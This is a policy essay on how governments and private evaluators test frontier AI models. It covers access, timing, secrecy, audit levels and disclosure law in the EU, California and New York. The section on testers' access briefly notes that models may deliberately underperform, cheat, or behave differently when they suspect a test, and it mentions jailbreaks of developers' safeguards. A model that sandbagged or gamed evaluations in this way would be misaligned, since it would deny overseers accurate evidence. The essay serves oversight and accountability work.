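AISI deserves credit for publishing its mistakes within a week of discovering them, when it could have protected its reputation by saying much less. But it was reporting on its own mistakes, and it presented the episode partly as the kind of discovery it exists to make. An outside review would help, and AISI said in August that it intended to ask METR for one.

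### What aviation learned about misplaced reliance

Two aviation disasters show how people can rely on a check that nobody has really made.

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the safety case should have revealed the danger. BAE Systems had written the safety case for the Ministry of Defence, and the ministry had hired another defence company, QinetiQ, as an independent adviser. The ministry's team relied on both companies.

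When BAE Systems presented the work to the ministry as finished, it had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and it did not make this clear. QinetiQ supported the work without reading BAE's reports. Much of the effort went into producing documents, because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record must be safe.

After the review, the government set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 to regulate military flying independently of the people who run and pay for the aircraft. Haddon-Cave also recommended calling safety cases "risk cases" and keeping them short and easy to understand.

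QinetiQ's name on the project made the safety case look better checked than it was. AISI's name in a system card can have the same effect if the developer doesn't say what AISI examined. AISI runs its own tests, so it can't repeat QinetiQ's mistake in quite the same way, but readers can still repeat the ministry's by assuming that AISI has checked the whole argument.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegated much of the certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees whom it authorised to act on its behalf. Airlines and foreign regulators relied on the FAA in turn. Two crashes of the aircraft, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

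Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing first designed it for rare manoeuvres at high speed, then extended it to low speeds and gave it much more power. In 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA had not received complete information about these changes.

The House of Representatives' transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a similar fault in a simulator, while Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would react in about four. Some of the employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew of the result but did not pass it on. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

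In December 2020, Congress passed a law that requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who do this work. It also forbids companies from interfering with them and requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. On new and critical designs, the law limits what the FAA may delegate until it has checked the underlying assumptions itself.

No regulator delegates certification work to AI developers, as the FAA did to Boeing, but government evaluators still depend on developers for information about their products. AISI can't know that a developer has strengthened a model after the test unless somebody tells it. The FAA missed the details of MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, even though it had the legal power to demand them. AISI has no such power, so it is in a weaker position.

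### A proposal for independent audits

Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors with deep access to confidential information check developers' safety and security claims. They don't want the public to rely only on companies' own assessments, or to rely on governments alone for the necessary expertise and speed.

The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction. Auditors would examine the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions and uses unreleased models internally. AISI's tests of a single model cover only a small part of this.

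The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much an auditor has taken on trust:

- **AAL-1** corresponds to the best current practice. The auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this as the minimum for all frontier developers.
- **AAL-2** requires more confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at its risks. It is the near-term goal for the leading companies.
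- **AAL-3** would leave still fewer assumptions unchecked. Auditors don't yet have the technical or organisational means to reach it.
- **AAL-4**, also out of reach for now, would let auditors rule out any significant deception by the company.

The levels would make a citation much easier to interpret. A developer that now writes "AISI tested our model" would have to say how much AISI relied on information from the developer. AISI's tests are probably close to AAL-1 for the subjects they cover. AISI sometimes gets unusually good access to safeguards, but it still relies on the developer to tell it whether it tested the right version.

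To count as independent, auditors would have to be free from commercial and political influence. They would disclose their financial ties and have to wait before moving between jobs at an auditor and a developer. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Auditors would choose their own measures and criteria, and the company could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence the conclusions.

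AISI is fairly free from commercial influence because developers don't pay for its tests, but neither AISI nor CAISI is free from political influence. Private auditors would probably be less exposed to political influence and more exposed to commercial influence. Brundage and colleagues recognise the danger of letting companies pay their own auditors, and call for urgent work on other ways to fund audits. One option would be a levy on all developers, which an independent body would use to pay an auditor it chooses.

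They also recommend an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The new body would be a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have to approve its standards. This leaves some room for political influence, but the government would approve general rules, not individual results.

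Many of the paper's contributors work at organisations that could benefit from more demand for audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions. These people also know the work best, so their interest is no reason to reject the proposal. But the disclosure rule they propose for auditors should apply to anyone who helps write the standards, including AISI. AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it wants to develop best practice with developers, and that this could later inform formal standards. If AISI then tests models against those standards, it will have a milder version of the NSA's double role.

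## Who gets access to the models, and who may read the results?

Even a skilled, independent evaluator can test only what the developer gives it access to. Readers then depend on what the evaluator, the developer and sometimes a government are willing to publish.

### From the customer's interface to the developer's files

Developers can give testers five main kinds of access. Each helps with different claims, and many tests combine several.

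A tester using the ordinary interface sends requests and reads answers as a customer would. This access is enough to show that the public product can do something dangerous, or that an ordinary user can get past its safeguards. It can't support a claim that the model lacks an ability, because the model may refuse tasks it could do.

Refusals can hide what a model is able to do, so a claim that it can't do something requires, at a minimum, testing a version with fewer refusals. The tester still has to rule out that the model lacked the right tools or failed on purpose.

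Testers can better judge why a model did something if they can read its full reasoning, which developers often hide from customers. The reasoning may show whether the model found a task too hard, cheated, or suspected it was being tested. Comparing models requires the same access to each, which AISI lacked in its sabotage tests. Access to reasoning is also losing some of its value, because GPT-6 Astra can solve fairly long problems without writing its reasoning out.

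Access to the weights lets testers train the model further and study its internal activity. Further training is one of the better checks on a model that may be holding back. Testers can also look for internal activity linked to suspicion of being tested, suppress it, and see whether the model behaves worse. This could support a claim about behavior outside tests in a way that additional ordinary test runs can't, though the methods are still immature. Developers guard weights closely because a thief could run the model without safeguards. They can provide much of the benefit by letting testers train and inspect a copy on the developer's computers.

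The developer's own documents cover matters that no test of the model can, such as how the developer trained it, which version it released, and how fast its staff react when a monitor raises an alarm. METR used OpenAI's incident reports when it assessed GPT-5.6 Sol. But a tester who reads only the documents the developer has selected has to trust that the developer left out nothing important.

If testers fail to break a model's safeguards, the result is more reassuring when they had deeper access. That access can also make a successful attack less alarming, as OpenAI argued about AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. Testers could settle such disputes by attacking the safeguards twice, once with the extra information and once through the ordinary interface. If they succeeded only with live feedback from the filters, the developer would know how much its safety depends on keeping that feedback from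 attackers.

Evaluators can get very deep access to some models without asking anyone. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model in June 2026, so anyone can download the weights, remove the refusals and retrain the model. Evaluators would need the developer's permission to do any of this with a closed American model.

### How long do testers get?

The time available for testing varies from a few days to several months. Governments can work quickly, as two recent reports on Chinese models show. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which is 21 pages long, appeared 22 days after the model's release. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 only a week after that model's release.

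| Work | Time |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research's tests of GPT-6 Astra for deception | 3 days |
| Trajectory Labs' adaptation of an old attack to Claude Fable 5's launch safeguards | 5 days |
| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | 7 days from the model's release to the report |
| AISI's automated tests, with checks and reporting, as described in 2024 | 1 to 2 weeks |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | 22 days from the model's release to the report |
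| Four private organisations on GPT-5.6's safeguards | More than a month |
| Barrett and colleagues' review of Google DeepMind's safety case | 3 months, part-time |

A week of testing may be enough to show that a model can do something, but it is much less convincing evidence that the model can't.

Calendar time is also a crude measure. Astra's 29-hour browser attack used up to 64 copies of the model, and a tester with one copy might have needed weeks. A citation should therefore include the hours of expert work, the number of attempts and the computing budget. OpenAI gives the hours for AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5, but no time for many other tests.

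### The new American rules of 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave officials 60 days to set up the classified hacking tests and design a voluntary framework for early access. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether its model counts as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.

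The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), places the 30 days before the developer's planned release of the model "to other trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. News reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release, but a partner such as a bank or a power company might get the model before the public does. The order does not mention foreign governments. If AISI counted as a trusted partner, a developer that followed the framework might withhold the model from AISI until the American government's 30 days were over.

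A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on the models it reviewed while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's summary of that report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, identifies one of the officials as Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and share its findings inside the government. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, so the pause may have been partly about who was in charge.

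On 12 June the Commerce Department placed export controls on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and the public lost access to both until Anthropic had strengthened their security. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that such a scheme is voluntary in name only. The Center is a liberal think tank that often opposes the administration, but its argument is persuasive because OpenAI had just seen a rival lose its main products.

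Officials finished the framework by early August. On 4 August they went through it with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the same day that the White House planned to give the details only to companies that took part. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Conner lists among those questions whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

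### The dispute over British access

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving AISI access. IT Pro asked the company why but had received no answer when it published *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. According to the Financial Times, British officials were worried about a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

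Anthropic's announcement suggests a narrower explanation. According to Jones, Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain US organisations and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including foreign ones. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards than Anthropic's public models, and the US government had restricted the previous version less than three months earlier. Anthropic therefore had good reason to be careful about sending the model abroad, regardless of what it expected AISI to find.

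OpenAI made a different choice that week. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, as a British government spokesperson told IT Pro.

On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. The request came from Cairncross's office, according to Kelly. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

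A senior official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's test of Astra three weeks earlier, unless American agencies had already finished with the model. The official may instead have been describing a rule in the unpublished framework that the companies had not applied to Astra.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request. When Reuters reported the story, in an article carried by the Straits Times, neither the companies nor the administration had commented. Developers may again give AISI early access to their models, but nobody requires them to. AISI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest hacking range, though perhaps only after the model's release.

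Losing early access affected the models differently. AISI could still buy ordinary access to Opus 5.5 as soon as it was on sale and look for jailbreaks then, but it could no longer warn Anthropic about them before the public could use them. AISI could not buy access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered it only to approved American organisations. AISI could test Claude Fable 5.1, the public model that Anthropic announced alongside Mythos, but Fable's extra safeguards would have hidden much of what AISI wanted to measure.

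### Why did a report on Kimi K3 still appear?

CAISI published its report on GLM-5.2 on 8 July, a month after the reported pause, and its joint report with AISI on Kimi K3 on 23 July. The pause most likely applied to American models that developers had shared in confidence, whereas GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are Chinese and open-weight. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework relies on cooperation with developers and leaves out open models. It quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, who said the framework was never going to be "the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

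The arguments for secrecy are also weaker for such models. CAISI owes Moonshot no confidentiality, and anyone who downloads the weights can repeat many of the tests.

There was also political demand for these reports. In a letter published on 30 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd raised the reported halt with Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He praised CAISI for showing the public how Chinese models compare with American ones. The exact terms of the halt are not public, and officials may have relaxed it by July.

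Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step company network test in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed. In April, OpenAI published the same AISI score for GPT-5.5 in its system card, so readers can compare the two models. They won't be able to compare models on the NSA's classified tests unless someone releases those scores too.

Reports on open models can also support a safety case for a different model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6. A developer that wants to release a model of similar ability could argue that it adds little danger, because attackers can already download one. The developer would have to show that attackers could use the open model, which needs expensive hardware. Like other comparisons with earlier models, this argument gets weaker each time developers repeat it.

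### Using evidence that readers cannot see

Some readers of a safety case, such as a regulator or a company's board, may be allowed to see a secret report that the public cannot. Developers and evaluators have four main ways to handle such a report.

| Method | What the public learns | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Bare statement that testing took place | Who tested the model | Everything about the result |
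| Summary approved by the evaluator | The result, in wording the evaluator accepts | The quality of the test |
| Full disclosure to a regulator | The regulator's decision | The regulator's skill and motives |
| Review by cleared third parties | The reviewers' conclusion | The choice of reviewers and their freedom to disagree |

In the earlier invented example, one clean test by the evaluator raised the regulator's confidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability from 80% to 95%, assuming she could read the report herself.

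Suppose she has only the developer's statement that the result was reassuring, and thinks there is a 20% chance that the developer would have written it whatever the test found. The statement is then about 2.7 times as likely if the model lacks the ability as if it has it, and her confidence rises to 91%. If AISI has approved the statement, she might lower that 20% to 2%, which raises her confidence to 94.6%. If the developer says only that AISI tested the model, her confidence stays at 80%, because the developer would have said that whatever the test found.

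By this estimate, AISI's approval recovers most of the value of the full report and takes AISI perhaps an hour of reading. But the estimate holds only if the test was as good as she thinks, and only someone who reads the full report can discover a mistake like the faulty instructions in some of AISI's July runs. Approval also means little if AISI can't refuse it, so the testing agreement should let AISI say publicly that it disagrees with a summary.

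Full disclosure to a regulator is the best option when the regulator has to make a decision, because they can check how the tests were done and question the testers. However, no British or American agency has this role for AI models. The American framework gives officials access to the models, which is in some ways stronger than disclosure, but the order has them share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

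Reviewers with security clearance, such as the research centres that the Federation of American Scientists proposes as assessors, could check a secret result and publish a conclusion. Their work would be most useful if they also looked at how the developer used the result in its argument, because the argument can be bad even if the test was correct.

British courts have used a similar arrangement since the late 1990s. When the government relies on secret evidence in certain immigration and terrorism cases, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate reads and challenges it on behalf of the person it concerns. The advocate generally can't discuss the evidence with that person. In 2009 the House of Lords ruled that the government must tell someone under a control order (a set of restrictions on a terrorism suspect) enough about the case against them to give the advocate effective instructions.

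The same minimum would suit AI. A developer could publish the subject of a secret test, the claim it supports and the general direction of the result. An outside biologist could then suggest questions for the cleared reviewers, such as whether the testers had given the model photographs of a failed experiment.

How much a safety case can rely on a secret result depends on what else supports the claim. If the result only corroborates other evidence, the public can ignore it and judge the rest. But the public can't assess a claim that rests mainly on the secret result, and the developer should say so. The developer could then offer two versions of the argument, a full one for readers with clearance and a public one that leaves out the secret evidence and makes a weaker claim.

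### How much secrecy is justified?

Publishing some details would help attackers. A report that explains how testers broke a filter would show others how to break it, and a biology report may reveal which step has been stopping people from making a weapon. Hacking tests can also find unfixed software flaws. The White House's stated reason for reviewing models before Britain was to secure American systems first, which is a serious reason if the models can find such flaws.

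Published tests also become less reliable over time. If the tasks get into a model's training data, later scores may reflect memorized answers. Developers have trade secrets to protect, and a developer that expects its internal documents to appear in a report will probably hand over fewer of them.

These are good reasons to keep tasks, attack methods and some company information secret. Most of them don't apply to a score, a test date or the number of attempts. The reasons also often expire. Once companies have fixed a flaw, for example, a report on it can usually be published, so a delay of a few months would often be enough.

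The secrecy of the American framework is much harder to defend. The president ordered that the benchmarking process be classified, but he did not order officials to hide the framework, which covers matters such as confidentiality rules and how developers take part. Forlini reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to keep it secret "baffling". Allied governments and American companies outside the process don't know the rules.

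Secret rules also make favouritism difficult to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines a government naming the Republican National Committee, but not its Democratic counterpart, as a trusted partner before an election, or delaying one company's model while a rival's goes ahead. As far as outsiders know, neither has happened, but under the present arrangement they might never find out. The think tank wants Congress to require disclosure and let courts review any restriction on a model. Conner wrote both this article and the list of open questions about the framework, so the two are not independent criticisms.

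The Federation of American Scientists suggests that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. This would reveal nothing useful to an attacker. Officials could go further and publish the whole framework except the benchmarks and thresholds. A developer could then at least explain what going through the process means for its model.

### What can a reader infer from a missing report?

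When a safety case lacks a government result that a reader would expect, the silence can be a bad sign. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that if a seller can prove at no cost how good its product is, and buyers know this, buyers should assume the worst about a seller that stays quiet. Sellers with good products then have a reason to prove it, which makes silence look even worse.

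The argument fails if the seller may have no evidence to show, or if someone else has forbidden the seller to disclose it. Both are common with government tests. How much a reader can infer from silence therefore depends on how much more likely that silence would be if the model were dangerous than if it were safe.

Suppose the developer's own test finds no sign of a dangerous ability, leaving the regulator 95% confident that the model lacks it. The regulator then looks for a government test result and finds none. The figures in this example are invented.

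| Why there is no report | Chance of this if the model lacks the ability | Chance if it has it | Her confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer chose to refuse access | 20% | 40% | 0.90 |
| The government asked every developer to refuse | 100% | 100% | 0.95 |
| The evaluator never asked for access | 60% | 50% | 0.96 |
| The evaluator tested the model but left out a result it normally publishes | 10% | 60% | 0.76 |
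| The evaluator has stopped publishing | 100% | 100% | 0.95 |

The figure in the third row rises slightly because evaluators probably ask more often about models that look dangerous. The fourth row has by far the largest effect because the evaluator knows the result and has broken its usual habit. Even that effect would not justify accusing the developer of hiding something.

None of these rows gives the regulator the extra support that a clean government test would have provided. If she needs odds of 50 to 1 to approve a model, she is still well short of them, even if the reason for the silence is innocent. The developer has to find other evidence or make a weaker claim.

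Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.1 falls between the first two rows. As far as the public knows, the company made the decision itself, but it was influenced by a government that had recently restricted Anthropic's models. The decision is weak evidence that Anthropic feared a bad result. The lack of tests of Opus 5.5 is even weaker evidence, because OpenAI received the same request.

A delayed report may reflect problems inside the government. A former American official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release. The results then stayed inside the government for months because Commerce Department leaders could not decide what to do with them. Outsiders could only have guessed whether the silence meant that CAISI had found nothing or something terrible.

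According to the same article, Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to get a standalone assessment from AISI, which had previously published only on American systems. The lack of an AISI report on DeepSeek's earlier models is therefore evidence about AISI's priorities and access, and hardly any evidence about the models.

The hardest case is the missing AISI test of GPT-6 Astra's safeguards, because AISI had broken the safeguards of the previous two models. AISI did test Astra's alignment before release, so it had some access to the model. A suspicious reader could conclude that AISI had broken Astra's safeguards too and that OpenAI had left out the result.

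One possible innocent explanation is that AISI never attacked the safeguards, because it had paused its riskiest cyber tests after the July incident and was still resuming them when Astra came out. The regulator should be somewhat less confident in the safeguards than if OpenAI had explained the gap, but she can't conclude much more. OpenAI or AISI could settle this in one sentence by saying whether the test took place and, if not, who decided against it.

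## What do laws require developers to say about outside tests?

The EU and California regulate some of what developers say about outside tests, and New York will too from 1 January 2027. The EU requires the most detail, but most of it goes to officials rather than the public. No EU or California law clearly requires a developer to tell the public why an expected test is missing, as AISI's test of Astra's safeguards was.

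### What the EU expects before a release

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that covers the most capable ones. Developers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act doesn't require them to use outside testers. One of its recitals, which explain the law without adding duties, allows for "internal or independent external testing".

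The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) goes further. Signing the Code helps developers show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Signing is optional, and developers may show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance.

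Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it must have qualified outside evaluators test the model for each systemic risk it has identified. These risks always include weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. The evaluators must get adequate access and time, and the Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. Apollo Research had three days with Astra, far less than that. AISI's automated tests take one or two weeks, which also looks short, but the 20 days include preparation, and AISI does most of its preparation before it receives a model.

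A signatory can skip outside testing in two situations, one of which is when it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still failed to appoint any. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A developer that couldn't use AISI because of a White House request would probably not qualify for this exception, since it could still hire a private tester.

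The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or have gone through the full risk assessment. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
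- The new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- No known difference between the models, such as weaker safeguards, is likely to increase the risk materially.

The comparison applies to one risk at a time. OpenAI could hardly have used it for GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking ability, because Sol completed AISI's company network test far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Smaller gains are harder to judge, and signatories must leave a wide safety margin for measurement error.

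The Code leaves unclear whether a model that skipped outside testing in this way can become the reference for the next one. If it can, small gains could add up over several models without any outsider testing the result.

### Does a test by AISI or CAISI count?

AISI and CAISI probably count as "independent external" evaluators under the Code, although it names neither. Such an evaluator must not depend on the developer for money, operations or management, and must reach its conclusions free from the developer's control. The definition does not cover pressure from the evaluator's own government, so political influence over CAISI would not disqualify it.

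According to The Decoder, the first draft of the Code listed the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, as a possible pre-release tester. The final version doesn't name government bodies as testers, but it doesn't exclude them.

A particular test could still fall short if the evaluator lacks appropriate information security, and after the July incident the Commission has reason to ask AISI about its own. A bigger limitation is that one test may not cover every risk. A hacking test by AISI can meet the expectation for cyberattacks, but the developer needs other outside tests for the remaining risks, unless an exception applies.

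### The Model Report

Signatories explain their decision in a Model Report, which they give to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office thinks a signatory is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the rest.

The Model Report is closer to a safety case than most system cards are. In it, the developer has to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The developer also has to describe the versions it is releasing, their safeguards and the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Officials might notice from those samples that a model cheated or that a test was badly configured.

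On outside tests, the developer has to cover:

- why it chose the evaluators, or why it used none
- what access and resources they had, unless they tell the AI Office themselves
- whether and how their findings influenced the decision to release
- any available reports by them, as far as confidentiality allows.

OpenAI's system cards rarely address the third point. The developer also has to say whether a government influenced the decision in some other way, which would cover a request like the one that limited the first release of GPT-5.6.

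The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except those that national security law requires. The classified American tests under Executive Order 14409 could therefore remain hidden from the Office. Signatories publish a summary of the report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive details.

A developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, a larger computing budget and serious incidents. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model hasn't changed. Each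 update has a version number, a date and a list of changes, which would have helped readers track GPT-5.5's three AISI scores.

### When the Commission tests a model itself

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself to investigate a systemic risk, or to judge compliance when the documents are not enough. For these evaluations, it can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or by other means.

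An official who reads a cited AISI report depends on a test that somebody else designed and that was run on a version of the model the developer supplied. The Commission chooses the question in its own evaluation and can insist on testing the version that Europeans are using. A developer can refuse AISI access without penalty, but refusing the Commission risks a fine of up to 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its recall.

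Even with these powers, the Commission's testers may have less experience than AISI's and no access to British or American intelligence about threats. The Commission is also likely to use the powers mostly after a release, when a problem may already have reached the public.

### Why California chose disclosure

California doesn't require outside testing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended an approach they called "trust but verify", in which companies, who know their models best, should publish what they know and independent parties should check it. They warned that transparency alone is not enough, because tobacco companies had distorted public understanding despite the available evidence.

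California's SB 53 does not require outside audits, though an earlier version did. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the July 2025 version would have required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety policies, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in egregious cases.

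In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend the law as a first step. They argue that legislators who act too early may entrench bad rules and those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm, while a disclosure law produces evidence for better rules later. They also say this approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims, which seems to overstate the law's powers. California's Attorney General can sue over a false statement, and the state's emergency office receives incident reports, but the law doesn't let either test a model. The Carnegie team does want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models. The team isn't a detached judge, because Singer was also a lead writer of the 2025 report and two contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI.

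### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies its strictest rules to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework that describes its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. When it releases a new or "substantially modified" model, it must also publish a report, which can be a system card, summarising its risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

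The word "extent" is vague, so it might be enough to say that AISI and two private companies tested the model for cyber risks, without giving dates, scores or the model version. The duty to summarise results covers assessments made under the developer's own framework. The developer should therefore have to summarise the result of an AISI test if the framework makes that test part of the assessment, but may not have to if the test is an optional extra.

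A developer may redact information to protect trade secrets or national security, but it must generally describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal body. If a testing agreement with CAISI counts as such a contract and forbids disclosure, the developer might not have to mention the test.

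The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law makes an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Earlier drafts set the maximum at $10 million and had no good-faith exception, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

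The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same wording on outside evaluators and misleading statements, but no exception for federal contracts. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), but it is not yet in force. The act creates an office that can make rules and consider further reporting requirements, which might include the evaluator's name and the model version tested. The state's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the law on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

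| | EU Code, for signatories | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside test before release | Expected, with two exceptions | Not required | Not required |
| What the developer reports | Evaluators, access, results and effect on the decision | Extent of outside involvement | Extent of outside involvement |
| Main reader | AI Office | Public | Public |
| After a change to the model | New assessment if the change materially undermines the justification | New report if "substantially modified" | New report if "substantially modified" |
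| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

The difference in fines is enormous. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, 3% is $600 million.

### A true sentence that misleads

Suppose a large developer writes in its system card, "AISI attacked our safeguards for two weeks before release and found no universal jailbreak." The statement is true, but the card doesn't mention that the developer relaxed a filter three days before launch because it was blocking too many harmless questions. OpenAI avoided this problem with GPT-5.5 by disclosing that it had changed the safeguards after AISI's test.

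In California, the developer has probably met its duty to describe the extent of outside involvement, but it is harder to say whether its sentence is misleading. In cases about statements to investors, American courts distinguish silence from half-truths. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court illustrated the difference with a child who doesn't tell his parents that he ate a whole cake and one who says he had dessert. Under the rule in that case, only the half-truth can be unlawful. The developer's sentence looks like a half-truth, since most readers would assume that AISI had tested the safeguards they were getting. But the case concerned a different law, and California's courts don't have to apply the same distinction.

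The state would also have to show that the omission was material. The omission may not have mattered much if AISI's attacks also fail against the relaxed filter.

What the filter blocks may matter even more. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. These include expert-level help with a biological weapon, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If the relaxed filter was meant to stop people from using the model as a hacking assistant, the developer could argue that its sentence wasn't about catastrophic risk. The state could reply that the developer's framework covers that filter, and that the sentence misled readers about how the developer was following it.

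The developer could also claim good faith, perhaps because the person who wrote the card didn't know about the change. But the exception also requires the statement to have been reasonable, and a company that didn't check whether its safeguards had changed would struggle to prove that. If its framework promised to repeat outside tests after such a change, failing to repeat them would be a separate violation. From January, New York could bring a similar case.

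In the EU, a developer that left the change out of its public card may still have kept to the Code if it described the change in the Model Report it gave the AI Office. If it left the change out of both, it has probably broken its commitment to describe its safeguards and how it tested them. That isn't automatically a breach of the AI Act, but the Commission could ask for the missing information and fine the developer for an incomplete or misleading answer.

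The developer could have avoided nearly all of this by naming the tested and released safeguard versions, as in the citation record for GPT-5.5.

### Should a favourable report reduce liability?

If a model causes serious harm and the victims sue, the developer may cite a favourable government test in its defence. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both leave other legal duties and remedies in place, so disclosing a test gives the developer no immunity. In an ordinary American negligence case, a court might treat the test as evidence that the developer took care, but not as conclusive proof.

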